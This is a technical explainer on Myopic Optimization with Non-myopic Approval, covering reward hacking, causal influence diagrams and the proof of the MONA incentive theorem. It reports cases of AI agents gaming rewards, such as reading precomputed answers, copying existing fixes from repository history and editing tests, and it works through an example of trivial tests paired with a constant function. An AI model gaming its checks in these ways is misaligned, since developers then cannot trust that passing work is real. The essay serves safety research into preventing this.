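# The incentive guarantee of myopic optimization with non-myopic approval: what it rules out and what it leaves

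## What does each step maximize, and which problem is this meant to solve?

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a method for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so training can strengthen an action whose reward comes only much later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and a score from an overseer (a person, a model or some procedure) for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The optimization is called "myopic" because it ignores later rewards, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer considers the action's later effects.

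Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method in *MONA* (2025) to prevent one failure, in which an agent learns a multi-step plan that earns high reward but that its designers don't understand and would reject if they did. The paper includes a theorem to the effect that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. How much protection that gives depends on what the agent maximizes at each step and on what counts as a step.

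### States, rewards and returns

An agent acts in an environment over a series of steps called an episode. Before step $i$, the environment is in state $s_i$. For a robot, the state might be the position of its joints and of the objects around it. For a language model working on a programming task, it is the conversation so far, the files on disk and the output of the last command. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps a state to an action $\pi(s_i)$. (Real policies usually give probabilities over actions, which changes little here.) For a language model, the policy is the network, and an action is the text it produces before the environment responds. After each action, the environment moves to a new state $s_{i+1}$ and gives a numerical reward $r$.

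The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most formulations discount later rewards, so a reward $k$ steps from now counts $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum, and setting $\gamma = 0$ ignores everything after the present step. The value of a state, $v(s)$, is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy.

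Most of reinforcement learning's power comes from $v$. Suppose an action earns no reward itself but leads to a state of high value. An algorithm that adds the value of the next state to the present reward will still strengthen that action. The state in which the agent took it then has a higher value too, so the algorithm also strengthens the actions that led there. Credit passes backwards through the episode, and the finished policy behaves as if it had planned, although nobody programmed it to plan. Solving a problem backwards like this is called dynamic programming. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the result "foresight-via-optimization". They contrast it with "foresight-via-reward", where whoever sets the reward has already thought about the future and gives more reward to actions that seem likely to help later.

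### Reward hacking, in one step and in several

All this machinery serves whatever number the designer supplies, and the number is rarely quite what the designer wants. Winning at chess is easy to specify. Winning at the strategy game StarCraft is nearly as easy, though as Farquhar and colleagues note, a designer may silently assume some limits, for instance on how many actions per minute a player can take. For open-ended work such as dialogue or operating a computer, it is hard to write a reward that matches the intention. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the mismatch as a gap,

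$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $r^{*}$ the objective that the developers care about and cannot observe, and $\tilde r$ the stand-in that training uses. On their account, reward hacking occurs when optimization moves a model towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^{*}$ gets worse. The definition in the MONA paper is looser: an agent achieves high reward in a way the system designer would not want if they understood. Its last few words carry weight, because the method is for cases where the designer doesn't.

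Training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether it is a real solution or a hack. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains this for coding agents whose reward comes from running hidden tests. Known hacks in that setting include editing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the inputs the tests use, and exiting early with a status code that signals success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, wrote one that searched the running process for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that.

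Whether a hack like this takes one step or several depends on where a step ends. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when a reward arrives, or when the environment sends back a response that the policy could use to choose its next action. A step can be any length, so a thousand-line program submitted in one go is one step, while two one-line commands are two steps if the agent can read the output of the first before typing the second. They draw the line there because they suspect that a sequence that can branch on the environment's responses is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, though they add that very long or very consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate.

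A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that receives high reward by itself. The standard example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells the user what the user already believes and the user rates the reply highly. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired strategy whose high return requires two or more specific steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

Trained coding agents already do this. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports trajectories, in both training and evaluation, in which a model found an existing fix in the repository's version history, or a finished implementation in a leftover build directory, and then copied it into the code it was supposed to repair. Finding the fix earns no reward by itself, but the model can't copy it without finding it first, so the two steps together fit the definition. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own model, describes the same pattern as a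 recurring failure in tasks of this type.

In both projects, though, the developers noticed the hacks. The *Maco-RL* team removed the version histories and build directories. Xiaomi went further and had a dedicated "hack agent" probe the cleaned environments until it could no longer find a successful exploit. The MONA paper calls fixing a hack after somebody has spotted it patching, and it works only for hacks the overseer can spot. According to the *MiMo-V2.6* report, the hack agent found many exploit paths that the developers had not observed during training and that their cleanup did not cover. The model had not necessarily learned to use these exploits, but developers relying on observation alone would not have known about them.

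Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones as agents improve. There are more possible sequences than single actions, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, for example by interfering with a sensor. Long sequences can also lead an agent into situations that no human has seen. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that people in unfamiliar situations may rely on the numerical reward because they no longer trust their own understanding, even though the reward is least reliable there.

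The proposal tries to remove the incentive to learn such plans rather than make overseers better at catching them, and it accepts that single-step hacks will remain. This is worthwhile only if single actions are easier to evaluate than long trajectories and single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues state both as assumptions in the post, and no theorem establishes them. A designer has some control over whether they hold, because the designer can choose how much an agent does before stopping for evaluation. Lindner advised Filan to pick the largest step within which the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which there is no recovery. That step might be a long stretch of work for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short it would have to be for a strongly superhuman one.

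### Three objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose action in each state maximizes the present reward plus the discounted sum of everything after it:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\big( r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$, the reward for the action that the policy takes in state $s_i$, and likewise for later steps. $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over the policy's behavior and the environment's responses. The bracketed sum is the value of the next state, discounted by one step. This term makes multi-step hacks worth learning, because a first move that sets up a later exploit is credited with the exploit's reward.

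Deleting the sum leaves

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; r(s_i,\pi(s_i)).$$

This is the greedy, or fully myopic, objective. It is the same as discounting with $\gamma = 0$, or as an optimization horizon of one step, where the horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count towards the current action. Later rewards no longer reinforce earlier actions, so useful preparation goes unrewarded along with the harmful kind. For example, an agent that has to read a file before it can fix a bug earns nothing for reading the file.

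MONA keeps the short horizon and adds a term:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is the reward the environment gives for the present step. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Lindner told Filan that $r^I$ will often be zero for intermediate steps because the outcome has not happened yet, so the approval makes up the whole reward. A designer may also produce a single score that mixes the two, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their language model experiments.

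Both terms depend only on the present state and the present action. For $r^A$, this means the overseer must judge how promising an action looks without checking what came of it. An overseer who did check would reintroduce the deleted sum through $r^A$. In the limiting case, which Filan describes, the approval equals the exact long-run value of the action under the environment's reward, and the MONA agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning again. The two methods therefore differ in how $r^A$ is produced, which the formula alone doesn't specify.

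The paper describes approval as a kind of reward shaping, an old technique in which a designer adds bonus rewards along the way to help an agent learn. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), shaping is supposed to speed up learning or bias it towards desired behaviour without substantially altering the optimal policy. In MONA, however, approval largely determines the optimal policy because it is the only deliberate source of foresight. The survey also warns that every extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, which applies to $r^A$ even with a short horizon.

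### A two-step example

This example follows the set-up of one of the paper's experiments, but the numbers are invented. An agent has to write a function that counts certain items in a list. In step 1 it writes test cases, and an overseer scores them for correctness and, loosely, for how useful they look. In step 2 it writes the function, and its reward is the share of the step 1 tests that the function passes, minus a penalty for long code.

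In step 1, thorough tests earn 0.8. Trivial tests, which only check that an empty list returns zero, are correct and earn 0.7. In step 2, if the tests are thorough, an honest attempt at the function fails on some awkward cases and earns 0.6. Code that lists each test input with its expected output passes every test, loses a little for length and earns 0.75. If the tests are trivial, the highest-scoring code is a constant function that returns zero, which is short, passes every test and earns 1.0.

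| Step 1 | Reward | Step 2 | Reward | Measured return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | Honest code | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | Hard-coded outputs | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | Constant function | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The row that the designer wants has the lowest measured return of the three.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no discounting, maximizes total reward across the steps. The highest reward that can follow thorough tests is 0.75, and the highest that can follow trivial tests is 1.0. The best totals are therefore 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 with thorough tests and 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 with trivial ones, so the agent picks trivial tests in step 1. This is a multi-step hack in the exact sense, because the agent reaches 1.7 only by combining trivial tests with a constant function. Trivial tests alone lower the step 1 reward by 0.1, and a constant function alone would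 fail nearly all of a thorough test set.

Discounting weakens the incentive to write trivial tests, but only gradually. Trivial tests earn a higher return whenever $0.7 + 1.0\gamma$ exceeds $0.8 + 0.75\gamma$. This happens when $\gamma$ is above 0.4, and practitioners mostly use values far above that.

A MONA agent compares 0.8 with 0.7 in step 1 and writes thorough tests. In step 2 it compares 0.75 with 0.6 and hard-codes the outputs, so the designer still doesn't get a working function. MONA has removed the hack that needed two steps, but it leaves a hack within one step, which anybody who reads the code can see. The designer can fix this by raising the length penalty until hard-coded outputs earn less than 0.6. The MONA agent then writes thorough tests followed by honest code. The same change doesn't fix ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent now compares 1.4 with 1.7 and still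 writes trivial tests.

The scores in step 1 are the approval. Tests accomplish nothing by themselves, so the immediate reward in step 1 is zero, and the 0.8 and 0.7 are the overseer's judgment of how useful the tests will be. Step 2 is the last step, so it has only immediate reward. Under the purely greedy objective, which has no approval, both sets of tests would earn zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

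MONA's choice in step 1 rests on a margin of 0.1, and Filan pressed Lindner about the corresponding margin in the real experiment. If the overseer scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would tie. Lindner agreed that the objective would then favour neither, but said that the model grading the tests probably leaned towards comprehensive ones without being told to, and that a human who found identical tests "kind of weird" would lean the same way. That seems reasonable for tests this lazy, but it is a claim about overseers, which the objective doesn't guarantee.

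A policy specifies an action in every state, including states it would not bring about. If somebody gives the MONA agent a set of trivial tests, it will write the constant function, because that earns 1.0, the highest reward available in that state. The objective still gives the agent credit for using an exploit that already exists, even though it no longer gives credit for setting one up.

The harm comes from summing scores over steps, not from scoring each step separately, since both methods received the same two scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites work that attributes hacking of step-level reward models mainly to this summation. That work substantially reduced the hacking by defining the value of a state as the smallest of the future rewards instead of their total. In the invented example, this rule would also favour thorough tests, by 0.75 to 0.7, if the minimum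 is taken over both steps. However, later rewards would still affect the credit given to earlier steps, which MONA prevents.

### How a short-sighted objective produces far-sighted behaviour

"Myopic" describes which rewards count towards an action during training, not what the trained policy can think about. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent with myopic training can still have a policy that works over long stretches of time, just as a language model trained only to predict the next token (roughly, the next word or part of a word) can write coherent paragraphs. In the post, they attribute this coherence to imitation, since the model reproduces short-range patterns in text whose human authors were planning. The model therefore has this kind of foresight whether or not its developers want it.

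Approval adds foresight that the designer can partly control. In the example, the agent writes thorough tests because the overseer could see what they were for, even though tests are worthless until somebody runs code against them. Likewise, an agent can finish a fifty-step project if an overseer judged each step to be sensible preparation for the next, although no step received credit for the finished project.

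Such an agent may be able to do more than the overseer could alone. People can often recognize a good plan that they would not have thought of. Lindner told Filan that he regularly reads research proposals he finds excellent but could not have written, so he expects that an agent could learn from his approval to do research better than he does. An agent may also work at a speed and scale no human can match, or come up with a new strategy and explain why it would work.

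An agent trained with MONA will not readily learn a strategy whose merit the overseer cannot see. The paper's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was not convinced, because Lee thought about the move for a long time and the commentators found it unusual rather than foolish. A top professional might therefore have given it fairly high approval, even if a strong amateur would not. He thought the openings that Go programs have since discovered were a better example, since people often have to play one out for ten moves before they see the point. He also suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement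 as the approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would help quantify how much performance MONA gives up, which is otherwise mostly a matter of intuition.

Farquhar and colleagues were writing about future agents for which monitoring and patching might no longer be enough. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the harm those systems could do was limited and that monitoring and patching would probably suffice.

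One widespread training method already has most of the structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to score well with the reward model. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[ r_{\phi}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

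where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the reply, $r_\phi$ the reward model, and the last term a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. There is one prompt and one reply, and no sum over later turns. A reply that flatters the user now so as to get an easier question next gains nothing from the easier question. If the raters ask themselves whether a reply will serve the user well next week, that foresight enters through $r_\phi$, which is where MONA would put it.

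Lindner therefore told Filan that RLHF as people currently do it is "kind of MONA already". The differences appear when agents act in an environment over many steps. MONA can combine approval with a reward from the environment, such as one for passing tests, and it specifies where the developer should split a long task. In Lindner's example, ordinary reinforcement learning might let an agent work on a research problem for a day and then score the result, while MONA might let it work for an hour and then evaluate whether the approach is any good. RLHF produces sycophancy, and MONA can too, because sycophancy can occur within a single reply.

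### Where the idea came from

In 2014 Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no goal of its own in the world that it might scheme to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues say this is conceptually similar to their approval term, which they formalize for use in training. Unlike Christiano's agents, their objective also includes the environment's immediate reward.

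Several pieces of work connect the two. In 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues published decoupled approval, a family of algorithms for learning from a supervisor's approval without giving the agent a reason to tamper with it. That year Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, partly because a policy might learn to optimize for something internally regardless of what its training rewarded. Uesato and others then studied process supervision, which scores the steps of a solution and not just the final answer, starting with mathematical word problems in 2022.

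The MONA project began as a study of process supervision, Lindner told Filan, and the team spent most of the early phase working out what people meant by the term. Some had used it to mean almost exactly what MONA does. By 2025 it usually meant rewarding individual steps and then optimizing the sum of those rewards, which leads to trivial tests in the example above. The team therefore chose a new name, which Lindner guessed would keep its meaning for perhaps two years.

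Farquhar and colleagues released the paper in January 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Lindner describes the contribution as a specific formulation and does not claim that the ingredients were new. The formulation started from the question of how to implement the idea in an agent built on a language model. It was also exact enough for the authors to draw as a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, and to prove a result about it.

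## What does the theorem rule out, and how is it proved?

Farquhar and colleagues prove their theorem in only a few lines, because it follows from the shape of a causal influence diagram. The theorem's meaning depends on how such a diagram represents a decision and on the exact definition of an incentive.

### A decision drawn as a graph

In a causal influence diagram, each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The arrows never form a loop. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a number, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its utility nodes. The remaining variables are chance nodes, which later papers call structure nodes. An arrow from X to a decision node means that the agent knows the value of X when it chooses.

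Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) instead uses them to work out what a machine learning system stands to gain by observing or influencing parts of its environment.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The utility is the students' test performance. Putting the lecture online affects performance both directly and by changing how many students attend. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and has read the reviews of a recent paper, which have no bearing on the test.

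The graph shows which variables can affect which others, and a structural causal influence model also specifies how. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this model as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P\rangle$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one outside source of randomness for each variable, and $P$ gives the probabilities of these sources, which are independent of one another. $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function for every variable except the decision, which computes the variable's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own source of randomness. The decision has no function until somebody chooses a policy. Once they do, the model determines every variable, and we can also calculate what would have happened if some variable had taken a different value.

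Many models fit the same diagram, because an arrow permits an effect without requiring one. Attendance might strongly affect test performance in one model and have no effect in another.

### The incentive to control a variable

An example with invented numbers for the lecturer illustrates what the definition has to capture. Suppose the average test score is 50 points, plus 0.4 points for each percentage point of attendance, plus 10 points if the lecture is online. Attendance is 80% if the lecture is offline and 50% if it is online. The average score is then 50 + 32 = 82 offline and 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 online, so the lecturer keeps the lecture offline.

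The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance if the decision can change the score by changing attendance. To test this, suppose the lecture stays offline but attendance falls to the 50% it would have been with the lecture online. The score drops from 82 to 70, so the lecturer does have this incentive. Comparing only the total scores, 82 offline and 80 online, hides most of this effect, because going online lowers the score by 12 points through attendance and raises it by 10 directly.

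In symbols, let $X_d$ be the value that the variable $X$ would take under decision $d$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total utility. The nested expression $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes the value $X_d$ while the agent still makes its usual decision. In the example, $\mathcal{U}$ is 82 and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is 70. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (what the agent observes when it decides), by the condition that for all optimal policies $\pi^*$

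$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right].$$

Their wording does not specify which $d$ the condition refers to. The earlier version by Carey and colleagues, who call it simply a control incentive, explicitly requires that, for every optimal policy, there is some context with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which the two sides differ.

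The condition is an inequality, so it does not specify a direction. If the direct benefit of an online lecture were 15 points, the lecturer would put it online and the score would be 85. Attendance at the offline level would then raise the score to 97, and the lecturer would again have an incentive to control attendance. The definition also excludes side effects. An online lecture predictably takes up disk space, but if disk space has no effect on test scores, the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

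Under an older concept, a variable has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting it at will, whether or not the agent's decision can affect it. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could bring that about. The instrumental control incentive covers only influence that the decision can have.

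The informal explanation that accompanies the MONA theorem is closer to the value of control than to the narrower concept used in the proof. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent has an incentive to control a node if it could achieve higher utility by controlling the node directly.

### The path criterion

Checking the definition directly would mean solving for the optimal policy in every model of interest. Everitt and colleagues prove a shortcut that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ to a utility node and passes through $X$:

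$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

A dashed arrow stands for zero or more ordinary arrows in a row, so $X$ can be the utility node itself. "Admits" means that at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive in at least one context.

In the lecture example, attendance lies on such a path. Illness affects the score, but no path leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. The lecturer also has no incentive to control the paper reviews, because the decision can't affect them.

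To prove that the path is necessary, suppose it does not exist. Then either no path leads from $D$ to $X$, or no path leads from $X$ to any utility node. If $D$ can't reach $X$, changing the decision doesn't change $X$, so $X_d = X$. If $X$ can't reach a utility node, the decision may change $X$, but this doesn't affect any utility. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ for every outcome of the random variables, so the expected values are equal. This argument holds for any policy, optimal or not, and for any choice of functions.

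For the other direction, suppose the path exists. Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 is copied down the path and the utility is 0. The two sides of the definition differ, so this model has the incentive, which is enough to show that the diagram admits it.

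A designer can also use the criterion to remove an incentive by breaking the path. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may gain clicks by making the user more emotional and hence easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer affect the utility. Farquhar and colleagues call this a special case of MONA with no environment reward, in which the click predictor serves as the approval. The predictor has to estimate what the original user would click on, so the remedy fails if its predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

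A design can also break the path before it reaches $X$. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analyzes a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its forecast comes true. If people read the forecast, the system can increase its reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle prevents this with a coin flip. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero, so the state of the world doesn't affect the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer until the outcome is known, so the answer doesn't affect the world. MONA resembles the heads case because the action still affects the future, but the future doesn't affect the action's reward.

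### One environment, two diagrams

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, the action $a_i$ leads to the state $s_i$, which leads to $s_{i+1}$, and so on until the last state $s_T$. Each state $s_j$ has an arrow to its reward $r_j$. Every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$ is a utility node for the decision $a_i$, because ordinary training credits the action with all of them.

The MONA diagram has the same chain of states. From $s_i$, one arrow goes to the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and another to the approval $r_i^A$. These are the only utility nodes for $a_i$. Later states still affect later rewards, but for this decision those rewards are ordinary variables. When the agent chooses $a_{i+1}$, a new diagram applies, with $r_{i+1}^I$ and $r_{i+1}^A$ as the utilities.

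In the MONA objective, $s_i$ is the state in which the agent chooses $a_i$, but in the diagram it is the state that $a_i$ produces. The diagram's label for the state before $a_i$ would be $s_{i-1}$. With the objective's numbering, the theorem would imply that the agent has an incentive to control a state that was already fixed when it acted. The rest of this section uses the diagram's numbering except in formulas for an objective.

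The path criterion also needs adjusting for later actions, because it applies to diagrams with one decision and an episode contains many. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, assign all later steps the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. The proof in the MONA paper relies on some such step without mentioning it. Once the later policy is assigned, the action $a_{i+1}$ becomes an ordinary variable that depends on $s_i$ and affects $s_{i+1}$, so part of the influence of $a_i$ on later states passes through the agent's own later behavior. In the earlier example of the coding agent, trivial tests matter in the second step because the agent responds to them by writing a constant function.

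### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares the two diagrams. When a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it has a control incentive over the resulting state $s_i$ and its two scores, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not over any state or reward from step $i+1$ onwards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode.

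For ordinary reinforcement learning, Farquhar and colleagues pick any step $j$ from $i$ onwards and write down the path

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j.$$

The path starts at the decision, passes through $s_j$ and ends at a utility node. By the path criterion, the diagram admits an incentive on $s_j$ and on $r_j$. Since $j$ can be any step up to $T$, this holds for every state and reward in the list.

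For MONA, two short paths establish the incentives within the present step:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^I \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^A.$$

Both pass through $s_i$, and each ends at one of the two utility nodes.

For the later steps, take any state $s_j$ with $j > i$. A path does lead to it from $a_i$, through the chain of states. The arrows that leave $s_j$ go to its reward, to its approval, to the next action and to the next state, and from there only further into the future. None of these nodes is a utility for $a_i$, and none has an arrow back to $r_i^I$ or $r_i^A$. No path through $s_j$ ends at a utility node, so the diagram admits no incentive on $s_j$. The same is true of later rewards and later approvals, which have no utility nodes among their descendants. (The printed proof ends with the condition $j > M$, where it should have $j > i$. $M$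 belongs to a variant of the method with a longer horizon.)

The coding example from earlier illustrates these statements with numbers. In step 1, thorough tests earn 0.8 and trivial tests earn 0.7. In step 2, the agent's best reply earns 0.75 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Let $X$ be $s_2$, the finished state with both tests and code.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal first action is to write trivial tests, which gives a total utility of 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. If $s_2$ instead had the value it would have had after thorough tests, while the agent still wrote trivial tests in step 1, the first reward would remain 0.7, the second would fall to 0.75, and the total would be 1.45. Since 1.45 differs from 1.7, the agent has an incentive to control $s_2$.

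Under MONA, the utility of the first action is the step 1 reward alone, and the optimal action is to write thorough tests, which earns 0.8. Changing $s_2$ to any other value leaves the utility at 0.8, so the agent has no incentive to control $s_2$. It does have an incentive to control $s_1$, the state that contains the tests, because replacing it with the state that trivial tests would produce lowers the utility to 0.7.

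The MONA agent's later states also have no value of control, which is a stricter condition to meet. No path leads from them to the utility of $a_i$, so even if the agent could set $s_{i+1}$ directly, by means the designers never imagined, it would gain nothing for the present step. The MONA paper's loose explanation is therefore harmless here, since the exclusion holds under either concept.

It also makes the result less dependent on an accurate model of the environment than one might expect. Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that diagrams only approximate reality. They give the example of somebody who made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves, an influence that a designer's diagram would probably leave out. An unexpected route from a later state to the approval would undermine the MONA theorem, but one from the action to a later state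 would not. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to know everything that feeds into the score, but not everything that the agent can do to the world.

### Having an incentive and admitting one

Theorem 3.1's negative claim is stronger than its positive one, although the wording gives them equal strength. Where the path is missing, the proof shows that utility is unchanged in every model that fits the diagram, regardless of how large the rewards are, how the environment works or what the agent does later. The negative claim about MONA is equally general.

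A path in the diagram shows only that some model compatible with the diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs an artificial model in which each variable copies its predecessor, and real environments need not resemble it. For example, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose later rewards are constant has no incentive to control them, even though the diagram contains the path. The positive claims are therefore accurate only as claims that the diagrams admit these incentives, and "admit" is the word used in the lemma that Farquhar and colleagues cite.

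The distinction matters in the coding example, where the immediate reward in step 1 is always zero. According to the theorem's wording, a MONA agent has an incentive to control $r_1^I$, but in this model it has none, because no action can change that reward.

The theorem suits a safety argument because designers want to exclude incentives in environments they don't fully understand, and the missing path does that without any measurement. It is weaker as a criticism of ordinary reinforcement learning, since it shows that incentives to control the future are possible but not that they occur in a given task. They usually will occur in tasks where early actions affect later rewards, but the theorem doesn't show this.

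The theorem also doesn't measure incentives. Everitt and colleagues note that the method can't compare their strengths, because the graph contains no quantities. A later reward is a utility node whether it is multiplied by 0.99 or by 0.01, so the diagram is the same. The criterion therefore only distinguishes a discount factor of zero from nonzero ones. In the coding example, however, the agent already stops writing trivial tests once the discount factor falls below 0.4.

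### What the proof assumes

The most obvious assumption is that later rewards don't count toward the utility of the present decision. Whether this holds depends on the training algorithm, which the developer controls. If the algorithm sums the scores across steps, the assumption fails even when each step is scored separately.

The approval must also have no causal input from later states. An overseer may think about the future as much as they like, since a forecast made from $s_i$ adds no arrow from $s_{i+1}$. If the overseer waits to see what happens and then scores the action, the diagram gains an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$. The path

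$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow r_i^A$$

then ends at a utility node, and the diagram admits an incentive on $s_{i+1}$ again. Most ways for a multi-step hack to return through the approval start from some version of this arrow.

The arrow is easy to overlook. Everitt and colleagues note that causal diagrams struggle to express causal relationships that change. Suppose an overseer normally scores actions at once, but a persuasive message from the agent could get them to wait for the results. A fixed diagram has to include the arrow if any action could have this effect, even if none has so far.

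Training data can't settle which incentives an agent has. Everitt and colleagues give an example of two diagrams that agree on every probability, for every policy, although only one represents the true causal structure and gets the incentives right. Something similar can happen with approval. One overseer might read the outcome while another forecasts it perfectly, and both would give every action the same score. Only the diagram with the outcome-reading overseer admits an incentive to control later states, but the agents would learn the same behavior because their scores are identical. The theorem classifies incentives by how the score is produced, so even where it rules out an incentive, a good enough forecast of a flawed reward can still lead to the same actions.

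The proof also holds the later policy fixed, since the path criterion allows only one decision. For the negative claim about MONA, the choice of later policy doesn't matter, because both utilities of $a_i$ are settled before $a_{i+1}$. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the later policy can determine whether a particular model has the incentive. However, a real agent uses one network for all its steps, so an update that improves one action may change the others, and the diagram has no node for this effect.

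The equality $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ holds for any policy, but interpreting it requires assuming that the agent is optimal. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict what an agent will do, assuming it is smart enough to do what helps it attain its goals. Those goals have to be the utilities in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) write that the analysis is relative to the model for which the agent is optimal. If training produces a network that pursues something else, the theorem describes a different agent from the one that was trained. Whether gradient training follows the MONA objective closely enough is a separate question about algorithms.

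Finally, the theorem represents everything that happens between the agent's choice and the end of a step as a single node, $s_i$, which the agent still has an incentive to control. If a developer defines a step as a day of unsupervised work, a plan that starts in the morning and produces its result in the afternoon falls within $s_i$. If the developer instead divided the day into eight one-hour steps and trained accordingly, the agent would have no incentive in the morning to control what happens in the afternoon. The theorem holds for either division, so it can't be used to choose between them.

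### Looking more than one step ahead

Developers can also keep the step short and count the rewards of several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this $M$-step myopia, where $M$ is the optimization horizon. In the numbering of the objective, where $s_i$ precedes the action, the agent maximizes

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j)) + r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},\pi(s_{i+M-1}))\right].$$

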